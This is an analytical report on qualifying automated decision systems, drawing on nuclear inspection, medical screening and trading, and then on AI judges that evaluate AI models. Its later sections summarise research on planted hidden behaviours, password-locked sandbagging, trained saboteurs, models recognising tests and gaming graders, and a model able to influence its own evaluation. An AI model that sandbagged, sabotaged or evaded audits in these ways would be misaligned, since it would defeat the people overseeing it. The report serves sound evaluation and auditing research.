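1. **A narrow, written scope.** IDx-DR looks for one disease, with one camera, in adults who have never had the diagnosis. DERM also has a list of exclusions. The tube software qualifies only for listed kinds of damage, but nothing stops it from passing a tube with an unlisted kind. Citigroup's hard limits in London covered single orders when the danger lay in the whole basket. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for Britain's nuclear regulator, points out that an AI component will fail any requirement written in absolutes. The scope therefore has to state which inputs it must handle and what performance is acceptable on them.

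2. **Known correct answers.** Inspectors can make specimens with known flaws, and the IDx-DR trial had an independent reading centre. The AutoPap trial met this condition only in part, because nobody re-examined slides on which the two procedures agreed. In Utah, physicians agree with Doctronic's software about as often as with each other, so a disagreement doesn't show who was wrong. Trading firms can check that software applies a limit correctly, but they have no answer key for what the limit should be.

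3. **A test that someone other than the maker sets beforehand.** The tube software and IDx-DR meet this, as does the Ringhals model, with some doubt about how blind its test was. ENIQ allows an exception. A plant can sometimes skip the practical trial if the model has already worked in similar settings and the plant can show that the incoming data haven't changed. Doctronic's own physicians review its renewals, and Knight assessed its own controls.

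4. **Version control.** Most safety standards and regulations require this, along with retesting after changes, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from a US scientific advisory body. Ringhals used a frozen model. The FDA can approve a plan for specific changes in advance, but Doctronic's proposed retraining is much looser. Knight failed here through an incomplete installation.

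5. **A route to a person for unclear cases.** IDx-DR has one for unreadable photographs, and the tube software has one for tubes whose supports it can't locate. The Ringhals model can only flag an area or pass it, so an unfamiliar signal could go either way. Citigroup's system did worst, since the trader could dismiss its warning about missing data with one click.

6. **Checks after deployment.** Most of the cases are weak here. Neither AutoPap's rechecks nor the FDA's conditions for IDx-DR cover the cases that the software clears, and the analysts at Ringhals trusted the model within days. Utah's planned monthly sample is the most regular check of unreviewed decisions in the table, but it belongs to the case with one of the weakest tests beforehand.

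7. **A named person or firm that bears the consequences.** Nuclear plants answer to their regulators, and trading firms pay for their own losses. Responsibility among a plant's suppliers and staff is less clear. Kinsey, in *Certifying the Human in the Age of the Algorithm*, asks who is responsible for a wrong AI-assisted call: the developer, the equipment supplier, the technician or the scheme that certified the technician. Kinsey, who heads ASNT's certification arm, expects the courts to decide if the industry doesn't. In mammography the radiologist decides, and eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, defines such software as an aid. Nobody has settled how a maker and a clinic should share the cost of a miss when no clinician saw the image.

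The conditions also depend on each other. A demanding test gives little assurance if the software can change afterwards. A named firm has little reason to improve if nobody looks for its mistakes, which is the case with IDx-DR.

### Why the fields count errors differently

Inspection tests concentrate on misses because a missed crack can release radioactive water, while a false alarm usually takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. ENIQ acknowledges that false alarms often get only secondary attention. Giving them less attention makes sense for a single flag but less so for thousands. At Braidwood, for example, an analyst rejected a correct warning.

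In medicine, a false alarm can lead a patient to have an unnecessary biopsy or take a specialist's appointment from someone who needs it. The FDA therefore looked at both false alarms and missed cases for IDx-DR. eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices* requires makers of such software to measure both but sets no minimum for either. According to the FDA review in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the thresholds of 85% and 82.5% reflected the expected number of participants as well as regulatory requirements. They were therefore specific to that trial, and a later device could face different ones.

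US trading rules require "reasonably designed" controls rather than specific limits, because no single set of limits would suit every broker. The SEC did not show that Knight's controls were inadequate until after they had failed. European rules require more testing beforehand, but Citigroup's London desk was subject to such rules and still had no hard limit on baskets.

The National Academies want regulators of safety-critical machine learning to move from investigating after accidents to having manufacturers show that a system is safe enough before it goes into wide use. The case for this is stronger in medicine and inspection than in trading. A fault in a trading program shows up within minutes, and the firm bears much of the loss. A missed cancer or crack may stay hidden for years, so waiting for failures is a slow and harmful way to learn.

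### Speed, shortage or accuracy

In trading, authority was delegated to software because it sends orders faster than anyone could approve them. Adelard warns that systems are hardest to validate when they do something people can't, because operators may be unable to tell when the output is wrong.

Elsewhere the main reason for automating was a shortage of experts or of their time. According to an NRC research poster, the nuclear industry faces a potential shortage of certified analysts. Ringhals's owner mainly wanted shorter outages, though EPRI Journal also mentions the retirement of experienced analysts. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reported that IDx wanted family doctors' offices to screen patients without an eye specialist reading the images. Saving experts' time was also a promised benefit of AutoPap, DERM and the screening method tested in MASAI.

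Better accuracy was rarely the main reason for adopting automated systems. The first mammography software was sold on the promise of better accuracy, which it did not deliver. In the other cases, accuracy was mostly a requirement the system had to meet before it could produce savings.

The reason for delegating a decision affects the baseline a system should have to outperform. If patients would otherwise go unexamined, a test that misses one case in eight can be a large improvement. If a plant is delegating to restart sooner, the system should be compared with the analysts the plant would otherwise use.

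### Two standards of acceptance

One standard requires the system to make serious errors no more often than the people it replaces. The MASAI trial used a version of this standard that allowed some extra interval cancers.

The other standard is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle of British safety regulation. An operator must keep reducing risk until a further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it is worth. This can be stricter than matching people, since an operator may have to add a cheap safeguard even if the system already does as well as people do. Adelard also thinks a system that offers small benefits on only some inputs is unlikely to qualify, especially if it can fail in new ways. But the standard can be more lenient than matching people if human checking is expensive and prevents little harm.

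### The weld radiographs

Di Francesco, Forrest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, show how to apply the second standard to a model that classifies X-rays of welds. They compared three options:

1. An inspector reads every X-ray. The calculation assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake, which is unrealistic but sets the hardest comparison for the model.
2. The model reads every X-ray, and the operator repairs whatever it reports.
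3. The model reads every X-ray, but an inspector checks any weld that it reports as having one of the two more serious defects.

For each true condition of a weld, the expected cost is

expected cost = sum over all model outputs of (chance of that output × cost of acting on it)

An inspector's reading costs £350 and a repair £500 to £3,000. An unrepaired defect leads to a failure, whose cost depends on the type of defect. The most serious is lack of penetration, where the weld metal doesn't reach deep enough into the joint. By the paper's assumptions, a failure it causes costs about £97,500 on average. A failure from a crack costs half as much, and one from porosity (gas pockets in the metal) costs a tenth as much. The table shows the model's test results on 246 X-rays, with the expected cost per weld.

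| True condition | X-rays tested | Called sound | Inspector reads all | Model alone | Model plus inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 77 | 72 | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | 64 | 2 | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | 45 | 7 | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 0 | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The model passed nine of the 169 defective welds as sound. It caught all 60 cases of lack of penetration, but using it for these welds still costs more than using an inspector because 60 successes can't rule out a future miss. The researchers' statistical method gives a 1 in 64 chance of a miss, which adds about £1,500 per weld.

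An inspector alone is cheapest for every kind of defect, and the model plus an inspector is cheapest for sound welds. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the combination saves £306 on each sound weld and costs an extra £1,666 on each defective one, so it is cheaper overall when more than 84.5% of welds are sound.

Suppose a project has 1,000 welds, 50 of them defective. Having an inspector read everything would cost about £425,000 including repairs, while combining the model with an inspector would cost about £217,000 including expected failures. But at the error rates in the test, the model would pass about three of the defective welds, and the assumed inspector would pass none. The combination therefore fails the standard of matching human practice, despite its much lower expected cost.

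Whether it also meets the ALARP standard depends on what counts as disproportionate. Di Francesco and colleagues look for the option with the lowest expected cost. British courts have required more since 1949, when *Edwards v National Coal Board* held that a precaution is required unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In the 1,000-weld project, having an inspector read everything would add roughly £300,000 in inspection and repair costs and prevent failures costing about £90,000, a ratio of just over three to one. If a regulator counted failures at ten times their cost, the combination would qualify only if about 98% of welds were sound, so this project would not qualify.

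In the paper, the inspector finds every defect and every unrepaired defect causes a failure. Correcting either assumption would strengthen the case for the model. The case for the inspector would be stronger if a failure could kill people.

The same method can show the value of further testing. For 100 X-rays of welds with lack of penetration, Di Francesco and colleagues put the maximum value at £5,107. For sound welds it is zero, because better knowledge of the model's error rate wouldn't change the best option. In inspection, by contrast, the required detection rate and confidence level usually determine how many flaws a test needs.

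The two standards can also conflict in the opposite direction, as with DERM. NICE found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, so a hospital aiming to match current practice could reasonably stop the second read. Under the ALARP standard, it would first have to weigh the roughly two cancers that the second read catches per 1,000 eligible lesions. At the company's price, each of those cancers costs about £3,400 to catch, which seems modest. The hospital could therefore justify stopping only by showing that the second read delays other urgent patients enough to outweigh the benefit of those earlier diagnoses.

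## Whether AI judges meet the conditions for sign-off

A developer could make an AI judge meet most of the seven conditions today if the judge had a narrow job, such as deciding whether a reply gives dangerous help. But safety evaluations usually cover the broader question of how a model will behave once people are using it, and nobody has a set of correct answers to check the judge against. The judge also often comes from the same company as the model it grades, and the model may behave differently because it recognises the test.

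### The conditions within reach

A written scope is easy to produce for a judge that compares one reply with a rubric, but harder for one that reads a long transcript for anything concerning, because nobody can list everything it should catch. Version control mostly requires discipline, provided the developer freezes the judge's instructions along with the model. A developer that rents the judge from another company also needs a guarantee that the supplier won't change it.

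Developers do less well on outside testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. It also engages external evaluators, but they test the model, and sign-off would require someone to test the judge. Keeping a test blind is harder with a judge than with steel specimens, because the tester normally has to send the cases to the supplier's servers, where they are no longer secret from the supplier. The tester would need an isolated copy of the judge or would have to use each case only once.

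An AI judge can refer cases to a person if it can answer "unclear" and somebody reads those cases. Somebody should also read the cases it refuses. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests AI agents on real-world misuse, reports that existing AI auditors either refuse to play malicious users or fail to draw out harmful behaviour, so the tested model looks safer than it is. If an auditor refuses to carry out a test, the developer should treat that test as not run.

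Checking AI judges after deployment would be easier than similar checks in inspection or medicine, because a tester can slip a known harmful reply into a batch without building a specimen or finding a patient. Few published accounts of AI judges mention such checks, though nothing technical prevents them.

An AI judge can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so a company has to bear the responsibility that the last condition requires. The state laws on advanced AI do little to ensure this, because a developer that accurately describes a poor grading method may still comply. If the developer uses a rival's judge, responsibility is as unsettled between the two companies as it is between the maker of IDx-DR and a clinic that uses it.

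### Known answers for replies, but not for tendencies

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives three reasons why safety analysis in engineering has no answer key:

- Severity depends on the setting. An unexpected arm movement by a robot is a minor problem in a supervised factory and a critical one in the home of someone with dementia.
- Experienced engineers can legitimately disagree.
- Nobody can verify before a system is in use that an analysis has found every way it could cause harm.

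Siddique writes about robots and other physical machines, but all three reasons also apply to AI models. The first two are manageable when grading a single reply, because a rubric can specify the setting and a panel of experts can vote on each case. The third is the main obstacle to grading a model's tendencies. If a model would mislead its users only in rare circumstances, nobody can label it deceptive until somebody has found those circumstances.

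Reactor inspectors can't know about every crack in a working plant, so they test their methods on specimens with known flaws. The closest equivalent for AI is a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden fault. If an auditor who doesn't know the fault can find it, that is some evidence that the auditor would find one that nobody planted.

### Blind audits of planted faults

The largest collection of such models comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers built and audited the models in four steps:

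1. They trained an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents that described it.
2. They trained the model not to confess, using prompts that had previously drawn out confessions.
3. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.
4. Another model decided whether any of the ten was right.

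The table compares the results with those of other blind exercises from 2025 and 2026.

| Planted fault | Auditor | Faults found | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden goal (July 2025) | One AI agent | 13% of runs | Not tested |
| Same goal | Many agents, findings pooled | 42% of runs | Not tested |
| Ten behaviours (July 2025) | AI agent, with people reading its transcripts | 7 of 10 | Not reported |
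| Deliberate underperformance (December 2025) | Team of people, 160 hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sabotage (January 2026) | AI agent alone | 1 of 3 | Not reported |
| Same sabotage | AI agent and one person | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| AuditBench (February 2026) | AI agent with ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs | Not tested |
| AuditBench | AI agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% of runs | Not tested |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of four human teams had found the same hidden goal in an earlier game. Anthropic also built an agent that writes tests for a specified behaviour. It distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it in 88% of runs. Checking for a known fault is evidently much easier than discovering an unknown one.

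Every model in AuditBench is flawed, so its results don't measure false alarms. An investigator that makes ten guesses about every model would also wrongly attribute ten flaws to a harmless one. Bishop's 1973 inspection study didn't measure false alarms either.

False alarms were the main problem in an exercise on detecting deliberate underperformance, run mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were sound but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditing team missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly,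 while tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

The sabotage exercise had the best result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. They then ran a lightweight version of the company's usual audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts for each model. The scores and summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage. But the overall report did not show this for two of the three saboteurs, because models not trained to sabotage also misbehaved in minor ways and had similar average scores. A human auditor caught both saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

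The judge graded individual transcripts well, but the process failed when it averaged thousands of grades. This matters for any release rule based on an overall score. The result is also weak evidence of reliability. Finding all three saboteurs shows only that the detection rate is at least about 37%, at 95% confidence, and flagging neither of the two sound models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

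### How closely planted faults resemble natural ones

Artificial flaws can mislead, as saw cuts did when engineers used them in place of fatigue cracks. Faults planted in AI models differ from natural ones in several ways, and these differences don't all distort the results in the same direction.

Some studies make the faults too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of the model, while a natural fault may be spread more widely through the model. The saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' study made no effort to hide. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

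Other features of these exercises may make the faults harder to find than they would be in practice. The underperforming models in Taylor and colleagues' exercise had learned to do badly without reasoning about it, so auditors could not find a plan in their written reasoning. A model that underperformed in pursuit of its own goals might reveal a plan there. In Treutlein and colleagues' exercise, the sound models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The saboteurs' scores would have stood out immediately next to a released model's.

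Training a model to follow a hidden rule can also damage it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 published models with hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. Their conversation scores had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and a classifier could often tell their written reasoning from the original's. Wang and colleagues repaired much of the damage by retraining the models on the same rules with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. One auditing tool, which reads a model's intermediate predictions, improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. Damage can therefore hide a fault as well as reveal one, and a tool that fails on damaged models may work on undamaged ones.

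How a fault is planted in a model also strongly affects whether investigators detect it. On AuditBench, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs against models that had learned the fault from documents and had weaker training against confessing it. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs against models that had learned it from conversations and had stronger training. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a natural fault, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing auditors on many kinds of models. A developer that quoted only the first figure would be selecting the models that were easier to audit.

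Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, report that no model with a planted fault yet reliably evades audits by recognising when it is being tested and behaving well only then. Such a model would be the most important kind to test an auditor on, and detection rates on existing planted-fault models can't show how the auditor would do against it.

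### Judges from the same family as the tested model

An AI judge can lack independence from the model being tested for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The judge may make the same errors as the model, one company may control both, or the model may be able to influence the grading.

Anthropic's evaluations include examples of the last two. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a June 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, points out that other Claude models did most of the alignment assessment. In about 2,600 sessions, one model questioned Opus 4.8 and another scored the answers. The post argues that their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, though it doesn't conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a more direct opportunity to interfere. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, Anthropic used it to debug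 the infrastructure for its own evaluation and acknowledged that a misaligned model could have influenced the results.

The third problem has the simplest solution, which is to deny the tested model access to the code and instructions used to grade it. Hiring an outside evaluator with its own judge addresses company control. Neither step removes shared errors, because the best judges from rival companies also tend to be wrong on the same cases. Human readers, fixed rules and tools that examine a model's internal activity are more likely to fail in different ways from an AI judge. A developer would still have to measure this by counting how many known harmful cases get past both the AI judge and the added check.

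### A tested model that can adapt

Unlike a crack, an AI model may respond to being tested. According to the LessWrong post, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. The post also says Anthropic looked during training for signs that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded. In about 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated in its written reasoning about how to satisfy a grader, contrary to the intent of the task. Tools that read its internal activity found some awareness of grading in about 5% of episodes. These figures measure different things, and Anthropic considers some of the awareness harmless, but a judge that reads only the text would miss most of it.

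Models' awareness of being tested seems to affect their behaviour somewhat. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports that the model cooperated with misuse modestly more often when Anthropic suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor than its predecessors. Anthropic found it among the company's most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected.

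Developers can make tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditing model real instructions, tools and codebases to build its scenarios from. The audits' realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Audits indistinguishable from real use should score about 50%, so these were still recognisable. The rate at which the tested models cheated did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about cheating on coding tasks but provides little evidence about rarer or more serious behaviour.

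Another approach is to train a model so that it stops adapting. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It also improved some models that had not been underperforming, so it could not identify which ones had. But a developer checking whether a model has crossed a danger threshold mainly needs to know what the model can do, and removing underperformance is enough for that.

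Prasanna and colleagues tested for hidden tendencies indirectly, by training a second model, the student, on a suspect model's answers to ordinary questions. The student could pick up the hidden behaviour without learning to conceal it as well. Across 14 AuditBench models, the suspect models admitted the behaviour in response to 22% of direct questions, and the students did so for 65% at their peak. As a control, they also trained students on a model with no planted fault. These students falsely admitted to 12 of the 14 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time, but to the other two 16.5% of the time, because a model pressed to name a secret goal may invent one. The method worked much less well when the student came from a different base model. It is promising because ordinary questions give a suspect model no obvious sign of a test, but nobody has tried it on a model that strategically hides its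 behaviour.

### A qualification plan for grading refusals

Because of these problems, an AI judge can't yet sign off on a model's tendencies. It is better suited to grading refusals, where it reads a dangerous request and a reply, then decides whether the reply gives harmful help. Experts can label such replies, and a recorded reply can't adapt to the judge. The plan below, which uses illustrative thresholds, gives the judge authority to pass replies without human review and requires a person to review every reply the judge flags.

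| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Fault categories | Plain help; a refusal followed by help; help disguised as a story or code; help in another language; help spread over several turns; help with added text meant to sway the judge |
| Blind harmful cases | 181 in each category, 1,086 in all |
| Required detection | No more than four misses in any category |
| False-alarm limit | No more than 12 flags on 1,000 harmless replies |
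| Unclear cases | An "unclear" verdict or a refusal to grade counts as a flag |
| New judge or new instructions | Repeat the whole test with fresh cases |
| New tested model | 31 harmful replies per category in that model's style, with no more than four misses in all |
| Human audit in use | Read every flag and 299 random passes from each evaluation |
| Hidden cases in use | Add 100 known harmful replies; suspend the judge if it misses four or more |

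An outside body would choose the cases and keep them secret from both the judge's maker and the developer of the tested model. Three experts would label each reply separately. Replies they disagree on shouldn't count towards the pass mark, but the tester should report the judge's verdicts on them, since leaving them out would make the judge look better than it is. Harmful replies may be hard to collect from a model that nearly always refuses. Developers already make variants without the usual refusals, and these could supply replies in the model's own style.

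If a judge misses no more than four of 181 harmful replies in a category, the test shows with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of such replies. The smallest test that could support that claim is 59 cases with no misses, but it would reject too many good judges. A judge that catches 99% of harmful replies would pass a single category 55% of the time and all six only 3% of the time. With 181 cases and four permitted misses, it would pass all six about 80% of the time. Passing the false-alarm test shows, also with 95% confidence, that the judge's false-alarm rate is below 2%.

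The retest for a new model is smaller, so it can show 95% detection overall but could miss a problem in one category. The retest is a reasonable compromise if the judge hasn't changed, and it addresses the finding that judges are more lenient with some models than others.

Suppose an evaluation produces 10,000 replies, nearly all harmless, and the AI judge wrongly flags 2% of them. People would read about 200 false alarms, the few harmful replies the judge caught, and 299 of the replies it passed, or roughly 5% of the total. At two minutes per reply, that takes 17 hours, compared with 333 hours to read them all. If people confirm that 19 of the flagged replies are harmful, and the judge detects 95% of harmful replies, it has probably missed about one more.

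This estimate holds only for the six listed categories. If the tested model gives help in a way they don't cover, the random sample is the main protection. It has a 95% chance of finding an example only if such replies make up at least 1% of the passes. Steam generator software has the same weakness with new kinds of damage. The hidden cases protect against the judge getting worse. If detection fell from 99% to 90%, the judge would almost certainly miss at least four of the 100 hidden cases.

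If the judge passed the test, the developer could publish a refusal rate based on its verdicts. Using the same judge to look for deception in long transcripts would require a separate test with its own categories and cases, and nobody can yet supply good ones for deception.

### Arguments over delegation

Anthropic argues for delegation in its work on auditing agents. Human audits take a lot of researchers' time, and new models keep arriving faster. Human auditors vary in skill and can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, whereas a developer can run hundreds of identical agents from the same starting point. Sheshadri and colleagues make a similar argument about repeatability. Human grading is also imperfect, as the disagreement among Anthropic's chemists showed.

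Speed and consistency are good reasons to use AI judges, but they don't make a verdict correct. A consistent judge will make the same mistake in every evaluation. Repeatability is most valuable for measuring the judge, because a tester can run the judge on the same known cases under many conditions and find out where it fails.

Clegg, Hawkins and Habli of the University of York and Lawton of Bradford Royal Infirmary are more cautious. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, examine an imaginary clinic that assesses the risks of surgery. One AI agent, in the role of anaesthetist, writes a summary of the patient's risks. Other agents, in the roles of specialists, write their own. An AI judge then scores how well the summaries agree:

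score = 0.3 × coverage + 0.3 × critical items + 0.2 × correctness + 0.1 × priorities + 0.1 × recommended actions

Each part is scored from 0 to 1, and the total is converted to a score out of 100. If the anaesthetist's summary leaves out a critical risk that a specialist has found, the critical-items part can score at most 0.4. Full marks on the other parts would still bring the total to 82, which counts as medium agreement, so the design also caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person.

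The cap doesn't help if both agents miss the risk. Clegg and colleagues give the example of bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave a patient's lungs vulnerable to high levels of oxygen years later. If neither summary mentions it, the summaries agree and the judge may give a high score. Clegg and colleagues also found that the judge's instructions didn't define some of its measures. For example, the instructions didn't specify how much to "penalise" inaccuracies.

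Clegg and colleagues conclude that a safety argument needs explicit measures, traceable evidence and calculations that a program carries out reliably. This is plainly right for arithmetic, because a developer has no reason to let a language model add up a score, but it may be too strict for the judgements themselves. Nobody can trace how the Ringhals model recognises a crack, yet the Swedish qualification body accepted it after a blind test. Traceability matters most where no such test is possible, as with a model's hidden tendencies. Clegg and colleagues' paper is a worked example without measured error rates, so it shows how a judge could fail but not how often. Grading refusals is a classification task, and the paper notes that most reports of adequate performance come from such tasks, where the judge doesn't have to notice that something is missing.

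Siddique objects to qualifying the tool by itself, because the same AI can improve or weaken an analysis depending on how people use it. Siddique estimates that engineers who start from an AI's list of hazards may spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking that list, which leaves little for finding what it omits. Siddique recommends arrangements such as having people and the AI work separately before comparing results. In the refusal plan, people who audit the passed replies should therefore not know the judge's verdicts. Mixing in flagged replies would keep them from guessing those verdicts.

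The two LessWrong critics concentrate on shared blind spots, while Siddique and Clegg's group worry more about failures nobody has anticipated. Kinsey's concern about missing liability in industrial inspection applies directly to AI judges. If a judge clears a dangerous model, the people harmed will need a company to hold responsible. Together these objections are strong enough to rule out letting an AI judge sign off on a model's tendencies, but a qualified judge with a narrow job, a human audit and a company that is liable would answer most of them.

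### Letting a judge block but not release

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that audits still need a person, and Clegg's group would send uncertain verdicts to a person. One compromise is to let an AI judge block a model or refer it to people, but never approve it. Other fields also grant the authority to stop something more freely than the authority to release it.

This compromise doesn't work as intended for individual transcripts, because a judge that refers some to people has in effect cleared the rest.

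The compromise is more useful for the decision about the whole model. A bad score could block a release automatically, while a good score would be only part of the case for going ahead. How well this works depends on what the judge passes on to a person. In the sabotage exercise, a rule based on average scores would have stopped one of the three saboteurs, while referring the highest-scoring transcripts to a person stopped all three. The person also needs evidence that the judge hasn't filtered, such as a random sample of unflagged transcripts and results from tests with planted faults.

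Live filters are the best fit, because adding one can't increase the number of harmful replies unless the developer relaxes its other safeguards in response.

Even a judge that can only block may end up releasing a bad model if the developer keeps trying. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of passing a model with a serious hidden fault. The developer retrains the model after each block and resubmits it, without removing the fault. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one pass in ten would be

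1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Real attempts would not be independent. If the developer uses the judge's objections to guide retraining, an unsafe model could be even more likely to pass, because it may learn to avoid whatever the judge notices. Inspectors have rules against counting repeat attempts as new evidence. A developer could follow the same principle by recording every attempt and reserving a set of tests, with a different judge, to run only once on the model it intends to release.
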